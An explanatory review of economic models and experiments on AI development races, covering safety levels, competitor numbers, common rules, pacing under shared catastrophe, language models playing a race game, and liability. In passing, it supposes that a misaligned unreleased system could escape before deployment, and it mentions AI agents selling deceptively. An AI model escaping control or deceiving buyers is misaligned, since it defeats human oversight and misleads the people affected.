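Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. A journal published the paper in 2016, and later models build on it. It makes four assumptions:

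- Each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. Precautions therefore slow a team down.
- The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works properly. If it does not, it causes a disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference.
- A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins.

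Take the case where every team knows how capable the others are, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by D. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can win only with a safety level below s − D. Overtaking is therefore worth slightly less than s − D to the runner-up, because that is the chance that its own AI would work. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s, since the leader's AI works with chance s. The runner-up stays behind as long as

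(1 − e)s ≥ s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without being overtaken, so it chooses a safety level of D/e, or complete safety if D/e is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same rule, and so does *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), which restates the model with all the payoffs written out.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. The leader uses exactly its lead for precautions. If it used any more, the runner-up would prefer even a tiny chance of success to certain defeat.

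With the same lead and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level rises to 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. Staying behind is now worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the runner-up, slightly more than overtaking. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, staying behind would be worth 0.25 and overtaking almost 0.3, so the runner-up would overtake.

Whether a lead is large in this model depends on how long precautions take. A seven-week lead may be plenty if complete safety takes a month, but it helps little if complete safety takes two years.

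### More teams and more information

More teams raise the risk because they shrink the average lead. In the model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and an upper limit, µ. The average gap between the best and second-best of n teams is then µ/(n + 1). If µ is 1, the average gap is a third for two teams and a sixth for five. With enmity of 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% for two teams and 83% for five.

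Armstrong and colleagues also looked at teams that know only their own capability and teams that do not know even that. The table shows the average chance of disaster under their formulas when enmity is 0.5. A µ of 5 means the teams can differ in skill by up to five times as much as any team could gain by dropping every precaution.

| What each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 5, two teams | µ = 5, five teams |
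|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

The race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because a team that cuts corners without knowing where it stands may be risking disaster in a race it would have won anyway. More information generally increases the danger, but when skill matters little and enmity is moderate, it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

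More teams can lower the risk. If teams know only their own capability, only the weak ones need to take chances. When skill matters a lot, a weak team is unlikely to win in a field of five, so the risk drops from 3% to 1.3%. But when everyone's capability is public, five teams are more dangerous than two because the leader is more likely to have a close rival.

AI developers are nearest to the bottom row, because they can test each other's released models and read public rankings. They know less about their rivals' unreleased models.

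Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, and lowering enmity by building trust or agreeing on common aims. Bova and colleagues tested a windfall clause, a financial way to lower enmity in which firms promise to donate part of any extremely large profits from AI. Losing then matters less, because part of the winner's profits goes to causes the losers also value.

For example, all the firms might pledge half their windfall and value a donated dollar at 60% of a dollar they keep. An enmity of 1 would then have the same effect as an enmity of 0.625. The leader in the earlier example, with its lead of 0.2, would raise its safety level from 0.2 to 0.32.

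Bova and colleagues found that firms gain most from such a clause when competition is most dangerous. They propose that it take effect only if every competitor signs. The clause may be hard to enforce, since a firm that won the race might be powerful enough to ignore the courts.

### A fixed pool of resources

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a new team brings its own capability. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead divides a fixed pool of resources, which could represent a limited supply of chips or researchers, among the firms in an industry. Each firm splits its share between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI.

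Splitting the same pool of resources among more firms makes the industry as a whole spend more on speed and less on safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. A firm with no competitors gains only time by hurrying, while a firm with several also improves its chance of beating them. That improvement comes entirely from lowering its competitors' chances, so the industry as a whole gains nothing from it.

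The model also has a critical market size, above which firms keep racing to reach AGI even though they would expect a net loss from winning. Below that size, a firm would expect a net gain from reaching AGI, even after accounting for the risk.

In an invented example, five equally matched firms are racing to build AGI, and one of them is certain to succeed. The winner gains 100 if there is no catastrophe. If there is one, every firm loses 100, including any that has dropped out. At a 60% risk of catastrophe, even the winner can expect 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20, so every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm that drops out can expect −60, because it still faces the catastrophe but can't win. A firm that stays in has a one-in-five chance of winning, so it can expect 0.2 × 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −52. It does better by racing, unless its departure would slow the others enough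 to bring the risk below 52%.

Dziuda gives the same reason in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. A firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it competes, so it may as well try to win. The article suggests this could explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the dangers of AI while spending billions to develop it. They may also sincerely want regulation if it also binds their rivals.

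*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models when to deploy AGI and reaches the starker conclusion that making the catastrophe worse does not deter anyone. The catastrophe enters every player's payoff in the same way, so it cancels out when a player compares acting now with waiting. This result depends on a player facing the same risk whatever it chooses. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, by contrast, a firm can lower the risk by spending more on safety.

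The critical market size also affects whether governments should restrict chips. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer. With few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because the firms can do more safety work alongside their capability research. Above the critical size, extra resources make AGI more dangerous. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Restricting chips in a market with only two or three developers could do harm if they responded by cutting safety work first.

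### The value of one more month

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Gan estimates how much faster firms race than they would under a common rule. His model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI outperforms human scientists in every field. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months.

Each firm devotes a constant share of its computing power to capability research and another 5% to safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. Computing power doubles every six months whatever the firms do. Safety knowledge builds up month by month and makes later, more capable systems less dangerous. Slower capability research gives this knowledge more time to build up, but also leaves more months in which something can go wrong.

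If any firm loses control of a misaligned system, the disaster destroys what all the firms own. Otherwise, each firm keeps a business of the same value and one of them also wins a commercial prize. Arriving early improves a firm's odds of winning the prize. With Gan's numbers, a firm that arrives a year before two equally matched rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three arrive together.

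Gan adds up the danger over the whole period in a quantity called cumulative hazard, H. The probability of disaster is 1 − exp(−H), so a 75% probability corresponds to an H of 1.39. The "value of a month", V, is how much H falls if every firm takes one more month.

To see how fast the firms will go, compare what one of N identical firms loses and gains by finishing a month earlier:

- **The extra danger.** The firm is responsible for only one Nth of the industry's hazard, so the hazard rises by V/N.
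- **Earlier income.** Receiving its payoff a month sooner is worth r, the monthly discount rate.
- **Better odds.** A month's head start raises its chance of winning by k(N − 1)/N², where k measures how strongly the contest rewards being early. As a fraction of everything the firm expects to receive, this gain is k(N − 1)p/N, where p is the prize's share of the total value at stake.

The firm keeps speeding up until the loss equals the two gains:

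V/N = r + k(N − 1)p/N

Multiplying both sides by N gives Gan's hurdle:

V = Nr + k(N − 1)p

A racing firm delays another month only if the value of a month is at least this high. Under a common rule, the threshold is just r, because all the firms slow down together, which leaves each firm's odds of winning unchanged, and the rule is based on the whole hazard.

Gan sets N at 3, r at 0.25% a month, k at 0.075 and p at 0.5. The racing hurdle is then 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month, which is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. At that point, if all three firms delayed one more month, the probability of disaster would fall from 75% to about 73%. No firm will delay alone, because doing so would bring only a third of that reduction and lower its chance of winning the prize.

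The table gives the results for different numbers of firms. In every case the prize is worth three times as much as one firm's ordinary business, and p falls from 0.6 with two firms to 0.43 with four.

| Arrangement | Hurdle, per month | Computing power used for capability research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
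| Two racing firms | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing firms | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing firms | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

In the model, firms must keep 5% of their computing power for safety, and when there are four firms, they already use all the rest to go faster. A fifth firm would raise the hurdle to 12.5% a month, but the firms could not speed up any further, so the takeoff period and the probability of disaster would stay the same.

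The common rule is so strict that capability research nearly stops at first. The firms finish in 69 months only because by then they have about 2,900 times as much computing power. Gan also calculated a milder rule that cannot delay arrival by more than 12 months. Under that rule, firms would put 7.7% of their computing power into capability research, and the probability of disaster would be 47%.

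These rules would be best for the firms jointly. Gan leaves out customers, who might want better AI sooner, and people outside the firms who would suffer in a disaster. Even so, the firms do much worse by racing than they would if someone could make them all slow down.

### How much depends on the scenario

The 75% probability of disaster is an input to Gan's model, not his own estimate. He took it, along with the 18 months and the number of firms, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. He also assumed that racing firms use half their computing power for capability research, and chose k to produce that figure. The row for three firms therefore repeats his inputs, and the model's contribution is the comparison with the other rows.

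Gan repeated the exercise with a 25% probability of disaster in the absence of a common rule. Racing firms still go much faster than a common rule would allow, but their hurdle is about seven times as high instead of 33 times. A common rule lowers the probability of disaster to 3.8%, a drop of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main scenario.

Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median probabilities of 5% to 10%. He argues that the figure for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates. If it were below about 11.8%, his explanation of the race would no longer fit, because firms would use more than half their computing power for capability research even without a prize for being early. A month of delay would prevent so little harm that firms would hurry simply to be paid sooner.

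The contest for the prize and the tendency to ignore harm to others reinforce each other, so it is hard to say how much each contributes to the gap in disaster probability between racing and a common rule. In the 75% scenario, removing the contest closes 91% of the gap if it is done first, but only 39% if firms already count all the hazard they cause. The average of these two figures is 65%. In the 25% scenario the average is 44%, which makes ignoring harm to others the larger cause.

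Firms also favor speed more when the takeoff is shorter. With the same reward for being early, three firms use 95% of their computing power for capability research if the takeoff lasts nine months at full speed, but 33% if it lasts 36 months. In a short takeoff, a month of delay is worth less because each month with dangerous systems carries more risk.

### When an extra rival makes nobody faster

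The table above rests on Gan's odd assumption that a fixed amount of hazard is divided among the firms. If a fourth firm joins and nobody changes speed, each of the other three becomes less dangerous. Gan assumed this to separate a new entrant's effect on incentives from the added risk of having one more project that can fail.

He also tried a version in which each firm adds the same hazard regardless of how many others there are. With his numbers, the hurdle is about 7.5% a month for two firms, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. With five firms, each is in no more of a hurry than with two. More competitors leave each firm with a smaller chance of winning the prize, while a disaster would still destroy all of its ordinary business.

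In the cases Gan calculated, total risk still rises with each additional firm, from one to five. Five moderately careful firms can be more dangerous together than three hasty ones. Anyone who defends open entry by arguing that it does not make firms rush would therefore also have to show that the additional projects are safe, or that rivals can contain a failure, a possibility this model leaves out.

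Polborn (2025), in *Competitively Irresponsible*, found a more favourable effect in an earlier model. Competition between two players creates the danger in that model, but adding more players makes them less reckless. All the players take the same amount of risk, and the most reckless one alone determines which amounts are possible. A new entrant could still increase the risk if it were more reckless than every existing competitor. In the fixed-pool model, which Polborn later co-wrote, additional firms raise the risk, so the effect of another rival depends on how a model sets up the contest.

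### Publication, restraint and audits

Gan finds that if all firms publish their capability findings immediately and in full, they slow down to the pace of the common rule without anyone forcing them to. Every firm works from the same discoveries, so none can get ahead, and each firm's research speeds up everyone at once. With N firms, a single firm's effects on the shared hazard and on the arrival date are both one Nth of the industry's, so the balance between them is the same for each firm as for the whole industry.

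This would not work as well in practice. A firm that publishes after three months keeps a three-month head start, and it may hold back its best findings. Foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out, would also receive the discoveries, as would criminals. Publishing findings about capabilities is also different from letting an inspector see how much computing power a firm devotes to safety, because inspection does nothing to prevent one firm from getting ahead.

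The model by Armstrong and colleagues would imply nearly the opposite. If publication made all the teams equally capable, the lead D would be zero, and so would the winner's safety level. A team in their model can still win by dropping precautions, whereas Gan fixes safety spending and assumes that everyone arrives together. Publication would therefore help only if it removed every private way of getting ahead, including testing less thoroughly before release.

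One firm's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If one of Gan's three firms cuts its capability research to 0.06% of its computing power, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of disaster falls from 75% to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction that the same limit would bring if it applied to all three. If one firm cuts to 5% instead, the probability falls to 65%, compared with 40% if all three do.

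When one firm slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times as valuable as one firm's ordinary business, where N is the number of firms. That threshold is three times for three firms and eight times for four. If the prize is smaller, the others speed up, because the restrained firm has made it easier for them to win. In the fixed-pool model, by contrast, a firm that convincingly commits itself to more safety should lead its competitors to slow down, and all of them can end up better off, according to UChicago Harris. In both models, the commitment has to be believable, because a firm that merely promises to go slowly gains by speeding up again.

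Gan calculated that if safety audits made every firm spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the firms would respond by using all the rest for capability research and none for customers. The probability of disaster would fall to 54%, compared with 4% if they spent the same amount on safety under a common rule on speed.

Better safety methods also lose some of their benefit because firms respond by speeding up. If safety research became 25% more productive, the probability of disaster would fall from 75% to 63% at the firms' old pace, but only to 66% at their new one. For this reason, Gan expects the White House Accord of September 2026, which asks companies for audits but does not limit speed, to leave the race as fast as before. His model does not measure how well auditors would detect faults, so it cannot show how much safer the accord might make each system.

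### What the three results depend on

The main result in all three models depends on the same three conditions: finishing first brings a reward that others cannot have, a disaster harms everyone, and moving faster reduces safety. A new rival adds another competitor to beat and may also reduce the share of the damage that each firm takes into account, as in the main version of Gan's model.

None of the models includes the danger that the winner will use its AI to dominate everyone else, so their assumptions almost guarantee that a sole developer looks safe. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, for example, a team with no competitors would choose complete safety and never cause a disaster. The models therefore support reducing the number of competitors, or adopting a common rule, only as a way to prevent accidents caused by haste.

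The most important assumption is that safety precautions slow developers down. If precautions did not, all the teams modelled by Armstrong and colleagues would choose complete safety, however many there were. The same would be true if customers rewarded safety so strongly that the more careful firm was also the more likely winner. In the fixed-pool model, firms would have no reason to neglect safety if it did not use resources they could put into speed.

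In Gan's model, the result reverses if safety knowledge does not grow with time. Each additional month would then only prolong the danger, so neither racing firms nor firms under a common rule would choose to slow down, and a rival that made everyone hurry would lower the risk. Gan sets the growth of safety knowledge so that a 12-month pause at the start reduces the probability of disaster from 75% to 40%. Both figures are judgements from the AI Futures Project's example, although that group applied the 40% to a system of safety assessments and risk limits, not specifically to a pause.

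## When fear of a shared disaster makes rivals slow down

In the race models above, each firm chooses its speed or level of caution only once. Real developers can slow down, see whether a rival does the same, and speed up again if it does not. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, work out when the ability to respond in this way is enough to make two selfish firms hold back without a regulator.

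### A safety threshold that rises over time

In the model, each firm chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past progress. Alignment research and society's preparations determine how much capability is safe. This safety threshold rises at a fixed rate, g, which is slower than the rate at which a racing firm's capability grows.

There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the chance of one per year (the hazard) stays the same or rises as the firm moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm caused it. A pause does not remove the danger at once, because existing systems remain unsafe until the threshold rises to their level.

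Until a disaster happens, firm 1 earns profit at the rate

exp(αA₁ − βA₂)

where A₁ is its own capability and A₂ is its rival's. The number α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and β how much it loses from its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. Each firm adds up its expected future profits, discounted at a rate r.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies, racing and pacing. A racing firm always goes at full speed. When two pacing firms are level with each other, they advance at the same rate as the safety threshold, and pause if they are slightly above it. If one falls behind, it races until it catches up, while the leader either waits or keeps racing, whichever is more profitable.

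### Why a selfish firm would pause

In a hypothetical example, a firm's progress from racing raises its own profit by 40% a year and lowers its rival's by 20%. Both firms discount future profit at 30% a year, and the threshold rises at half the racing speed. All these rates compound continuously. The firms start level with each other at the threshold, and the hazard above it is constant.

If both firms pace, their profits grow by 10% a year without danger, so each firm is worth 1/(0.30 − 0.10) = 5 times its current annual profit. If both race, their profits grow by 20% a year but may end at any time, so each firm is worth 1/(0.30 − 0.20 + hazard) times its current annual profit.

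| Hazard above the threshold | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 6.7 | 5 | Racing only |
| 15% a year | 4 | 5 | Racing and pacing |
| 25% a year | 2.9 | 5 | Pacing only |

The outcome changes at two levels of hazard:

- **(1 − g)(α − β), here 10% a year.** This is how much profit growth each firm gives up when both pace. If the hazard is lower, the firms would rather accept the danger.
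- **(1 − g)α, here 20% a year.** This is how much growth a leader gives up by slowing down while its rival races. If the hazard is higher, the leader gains by slowing down for a while even though its rival will not.

If the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, the same limits apply to a kind of average that Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard.

At 15%, what each firm does depends on what it expects of the other. Suppose both are pacing and firm A speeds up. Firm B then races too, leaving A in a race worth 4 instead of 5, so A has no reason to speed up. But if A expects B to race regardless, A would only lose its lead by slowing down. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead loses about 1.5% of its value if it slows down until a rival that always races catches up. A firm that cared even slightly about harm to the public might accept that loss, but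 firms in the model count only their own profits.

The firms also have to pause before they get too far ahead of the threshold. With a 15% hazard, evenly matched firms pause only if the threshold will catch up with them within about a year. If it would take longer, they keep racing, because a pause would mean a long period of danger without growth. With a 25% hazard, they are willing to wait about two years.

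Faster safety research makes restraint easier, because firms that pace themselves then give up less growth. If the threshold rose at three-quarters of the racing speed, the two limits would fall to 5% and 10%, and a 15% hazard would be enough to rule out permanent racing.

The model assumes that both firms know the hazard. If one firm believed it was 5% and the other 25%, the first would race. The model also assumes that a leader earns more than its rival but can never shut it out of the market or disable its systems. If it could, the rival's threat to race would be a much weaker deterrent.

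### Progress that rivals cannot see

Pacing works because each firm can respond as soon as the other speeds up. But developers often have unreleased models, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between developing a capability and deploying it. A firm can then race in secret until it deploys its new models, and by the time its rival responds, the firm has a lasting lead.

In the example, a hazard of 11% a year is just high enough for pacing to be possible. Pacing is worth 5, and racing is worth 4.8 if the rival notices at once. If the rival takes a year to notice, racing is worth 5.2, so pacing breaks down. At this hazard, pacing can survive only if the delay is less than about six months. At 15%, it survives delays of up to about three years, because the danger deters cheating. Above 20%, firms can sustain pacing however long the delay is.

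Transparency about internal capabilities therefore matters most when the danger is moderate. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing independent evaluators inside the companies, such as staff from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The evaluators would need to reveal only how far a firm had got, not its discoveries, so that its rivals could respond sooner.

The model probably understates the problem with secrecy, because it treats hidden systems as harmless and unprofitable until deployment. An unreleased system can speed up its owner's work, as OpenAI says Astra did, and a misaligned one could escape before any customer uses it.

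### Doubts about whether a rival will stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would prefer to slow down if everyone else did. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask why firms with that preference might still fail to stop. In their model, two firms each develop at full speed until they stop for good. The danger comes only from developing new capabilities, so it ends when both firms have stopped.

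If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by the point at which continuing would not be worthwhile even if the rival stood still. But they never stop earlier than a monopolist would, because a rival in this model can only raise the final level of technology or leave it unchanged.

The problem is worse when firms are slow to notice that a rival has stopped. With the same profit figures as before and a hazard of 50% a year during development, each firm is worth 3.3 years of current profit if both stop at once, and 1.7 years if both race forever. A firm that stops while its rival never notices is worth 1 year. Under the paper's formula, if a firm takes more than two and a half years on average to notice that its rival has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes. If firms notice sooner, they always stop eventually, but each would like the other to stop first, so they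 may go too far before either does.

Firms may also suspect that a rival will never stop, whatever it sees. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival "crazy", though a firm whose managers did not believe in the danger would behave the same way. In the example, if news takes two years on average to arrive, every equilibrium ends in disaster unless each firm believes there is at least a 64% chance that its rival is willing to stop.

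Better monitoring can backfire when trust is limited. Suppose each firm thinks there is a two-thirds chance that its rival is willing to stop:

- If news takes more than 20 months on average, the firms can agree to stop at the same time.
- If it takes between 16 and 20 months, they race until disaster. Waiting to see whether the other has really stopped has become cheap enough that neither keeps to the agreed date.
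- If it takes less than 16 months, a firm can afford to stop first, because a willing rival will soon notice and follow.

A small improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm, even though a large one would help. More rivals would also make trust harder to achieve. If four rivals each had an independent 90% chance of being willing to stop, the chance that all four were willing would be only 66%.

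If finished systems remain dangerous after development ends, firms stop developing only if the hazard is growing fast enough. A severe but constant hazard does not stop them, because they face it whether they stop or not. Raising the hazard by the same amount at every level of technology even prolongs the race, because firms have less future profit to protect. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, existing systems also remain dangerous, but a pause still helps because safety research eventually catches up.

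### People playing an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They paired volunteers online, and 340 completed the experiment. Each player ran a company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step, while Unsafe moved it one and a half steps and paid more that round. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

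The company that had moved furthest won 100 points, worth £2. Each Unsafe choice raised the winner's risk of a setback, which would make it lose everything it had earned in the game. Depending on the group, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90% for a player who always chose Unsafe, and half that for one who chose it half the time.

People chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both the 90% and 60% groups, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that the 90% group would be more careful. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe 64% of the time. People who took more risk in a separate gambling task were no more likely to choose Unsafe.

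The rival's previous move was the best predictor of a player's choice. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that the player would also choose it roughly doubled. This resembles other repeated-game experiments, in which many people cooperate as long as their partner does.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant, and was no longer significant when Fernández Domingos and Han excluded players' first moves. It also did not hold for players who had just chosen Unsafe. The researchers looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm these patterns.

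### Language models playing the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the two-player game, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

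People varied much more from one another than repeated runs of most models did. Pham and colleagues sorted the games into 11 common patterns of play. People used all 11, while every Claude Opus 5 game fell into two. Opus also reacted to risk far more sharply than people did, choosing Unsafe almost always when the risk was low and almost never when it was high.

When the researchers' instructions described a company's executive as highly willing to take risks instead of very cautious, the share of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. So if AI-powered firms let agents set the pace of development, a rival could not tell how cautious a firm would be just from knowing which model it used.

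Pham and colleagues also ran games with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither model chose Unsafe steadily more often as the number of players grew. But the payoffs also changed with the number of players, so these games do not isolate the effect of competition.

A model can also choose a move without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. The larger models may do better, but their moves alone do not show that they understood the risks.

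### From the laboratory to companies

Neither experiment tested whether fear of a shared disaster makes rivals slow down, because a setback hurt only the winner. A player who lost the race kept the money from earlier rounds and had no reason to worry about the other company's risks. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm has to worry about its rival's risks as much as its own.

The players also had much better information than companies do. They knew the exact odds of a setback and saw the other player's choices after every round. They could not talk to each other and were playing for a few pounds, whereas a company's managers answer to investors and staff and may negotiate with a rival for months.

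People's tendency to copy a rival is the result most likely to carry over to companies, because it also appears in other experiments. Copying could discourage racing, since a firm has less to gain from speeding up if it expects its rival to speed up too. It could also start a race if one firm took a risk and the others followed.

In a closer test, a setback would wipe out both players' earnings, and each player's progress would stay hidden for several rounds. If Fudenberg and Koh are right, players should hold back more often when the shared risk is high. They should also hold back less often at moderate risk the longer their progress stays hidden.

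## Whether customers and liability reward the safer firm

The firms in those models hold back because they fear a disaster or a rival's response. Customers could give firms another reason for caution, because buyers harmed by a product can switch to a competitor. Each firm then has to keep its product safe to keep its sales, which economists call market discipline. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, can add to this pressure by making a firm compensate people who never bought anything from it.

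Suppose a developer can save $2 million by skipping a safety test, but skipping it adds a 5% chance of a serious fault. Its customers are worth $100 million in future profit. If they would all leave after a fault, skipping the test would cost an average of $5 million, so the developer would run it. With no competitors, perhaps only a fifth would leave, because the rest would have nowhere to go. The average loss would then be $1 million, and the developer would skip the test. The loss would be just as small in a competitive market if four-fifths of the customers never noticed the fault, or did not care because it harmed only other people.

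### Businesses that build on a developer's model

Many of a developer's customers are businesses that use its model in their own products. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer selling access to several competing businesses. In one example, travel agencies use a chatbot that might give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. If it does, the agency faces fines or a damaged reputation, but the developer does not. Both the agencies and the developer can reduce errors by paying for more safety training.

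Competition leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profit. An agency with fewer errors has lower costs and can sell more, partly by taking customers from the others. Suppose four agencies offer services that are close substitutes (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1). Under Tsoy's formulas, a small cost saving raises an agency's own profit three times as much as it raises the industry's total profit. If doubling safety training halves the cost of errors, each agency would choose about 1.7 times as much training as it would if the four decided jointly.

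Going from two agencies to four, by contrast, lowers the amount of training each one wants by about 15%, because each has fewer sales and so loses less to errors.

The developer gains from safety only by charging more for a safer model. It spends more on safety when it has more customers, since one round of training benefits them all. However, it bargains with each customer over the fee and keeps only part of the gain. Suppose extra training costs 30 and is worth 10 to each customer, and the developer can collect half of that. With four customers, the training is worth 40 in total, but the developer would collect only 20, so it does not do the training. With seven, the developer would collect 35, so it goes ahead.

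Even then, the chatbots may be no safer. When the developer does more training, its agency customers save money by cutting back their own. Total safety stays the same until the developer alone provides more than the agencies would have wanted.

Fiercer competition among the agencies can also make the developer spend less if it charges by the token (a small unit of text), because that fee raises an agency's costs with every sale. An agency whose service is much like its rivals' loses many customers when its costs rise, so it will not accept as high a fee. With four agencies, raising the similarity of their services from 0.2 to 0.8 lowers the developer's share of the gain by about a quarter. A flat subscription avoids this problem because the fee does not grow with sales.

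In Tsoy's extension of the model, rivalry between developers does not improve safety. An agency that could switch to another developer can demand a lower fee, but the safety training is worth the same to it as before. This is partly because agencies and developers pair up before the developers decide how much to spend on safety, so a developer cannot win customers by being safer.

The model therefore supports the claim that businesses that lose money when an AI system makes mistakes will pay for fewer mistakes, and that the developer will do some of the work to reduce them. This is narrower than the claim that competition makes AI safe. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that the agency always loses something from errors.

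### Early release and similar technology

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) studied harm that falls largely on the public. In their model, two firms each decide whether to release an AI system now or after testing it in-house. Releasing a system reveals whether it is safe. An unsafe system causes harm, and the firm withdraws it and pays for only part of the damage. A firm that releases a safe system first keeps more than half the market when the other firm enters.

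For example, suppose each system has a 55% chance of being unsafe, and in-house testing would find any fault. In each of two periods, a firm selling alone earns 100 from a safe system. An unsafe one costs it 100 in liability. Two firms selling at the same time split these amounts, but a firm that started selling first keeps 80% of later sales. The table gives each firm's average profit.

| Technology | Both wait | One releases early | Both release early |
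|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 22.5 each | 26 for the early firm, 9 for the other | 17.5 each |
| Unrelated | 34.9 each | 31 for the early firm, 28.8 for the other | 29.9 each |

If two firms have identical technology, each does better by releasing early, whatever the other does. Both therefore release untested systems and earn less than if both had waited. If their technologies are unrelated, each firm releases early only if it expects its rival to, so it is also stable for both to wait.

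When a firm's system turns out to be safe, the value of being first depends on how similar the rival's system is. If the two are identical, the rival's is safe too and the firms will have to share the market, so being first is valuable. If they are unrelated, the rival's has a good chance of failing and leaving the whole market to the safe firm, even if that firm waited.

Similar technology can also make firms too slow to release. Suppose the systems are identical and have a 60% chance of being unsafe, in-house tests catch 80% of unsafe systems, and the first firm to release keeps 60% of later sales. If both firms wait, each earns 9.2. If one releases early, it earns 4 and the other earns 16, because the other learns from that release whether its own system is safe. Neither firm wants to release early, although each would earn 10 if both did.

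Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, but it is mainly a problem for the firms. In the second example, the public is also better off if both firms wait, provided that the harm from an unsafe system is at least 1.04 times the benefit from a safe one in a period. When a catastrophe is possible, early release is the more worrying result. Greater similarity generally worsens whichever of these two problems the firms have.

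AI developers use similar methods, so their systems may well be similar in this sense. The model still leaves out much of what a developer can do about safety. In the model, firms choose when to release a system, but they cannot spend money to make it safer, and they can always withdraw it before it does more harm.

### Who bears the harm and who can see it

The two models differ mainly in who bears the damage when something goes wrong. In Tsoy's model, agencies bear the damage from the chatbot's errors, so they reward a safer chatbot. In the model by Choi and colleagues, the public bears much of the damage, and customers never choose between a safer firm and a more dangerous one.

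Competition tends to improve safety if buyers bear the harm themselves and can tell which product is safer. Suppose a safer service costs $5 more and prevents an average of $20 in harm. A buyer who would bear all of that harm, and knows it, will pay the extra $5, but one who would bear only $2 of it will choose the cheaper service even if well informed. Buyers who can't tell the services apart won't pay more either, and AI agents that sell deceptively could make telling them apart harder. In these last two cases, a firm that spends the extra $5 risks losing business to one that doesn't.

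Liability can make up for harm that buyers do not bear. Choi and colleagues work out how much a firm with no competitors should have to pay. It should not be the full damage, because the firm does not receive the full benefit of a safe system either. The right amount is

L = D/(1 + C)

where D is the total damage and C is the benefit to customers for each dollar of the firm's profit. If a safe system earns the firm $100 million and gives customers $300 million in benefits, C is 3. An unsafe system that does $8 billion of damage should then cost the firm $2 billion. If the firm had to pay the full $8 billion, it might hold back a system that was worth releasing.

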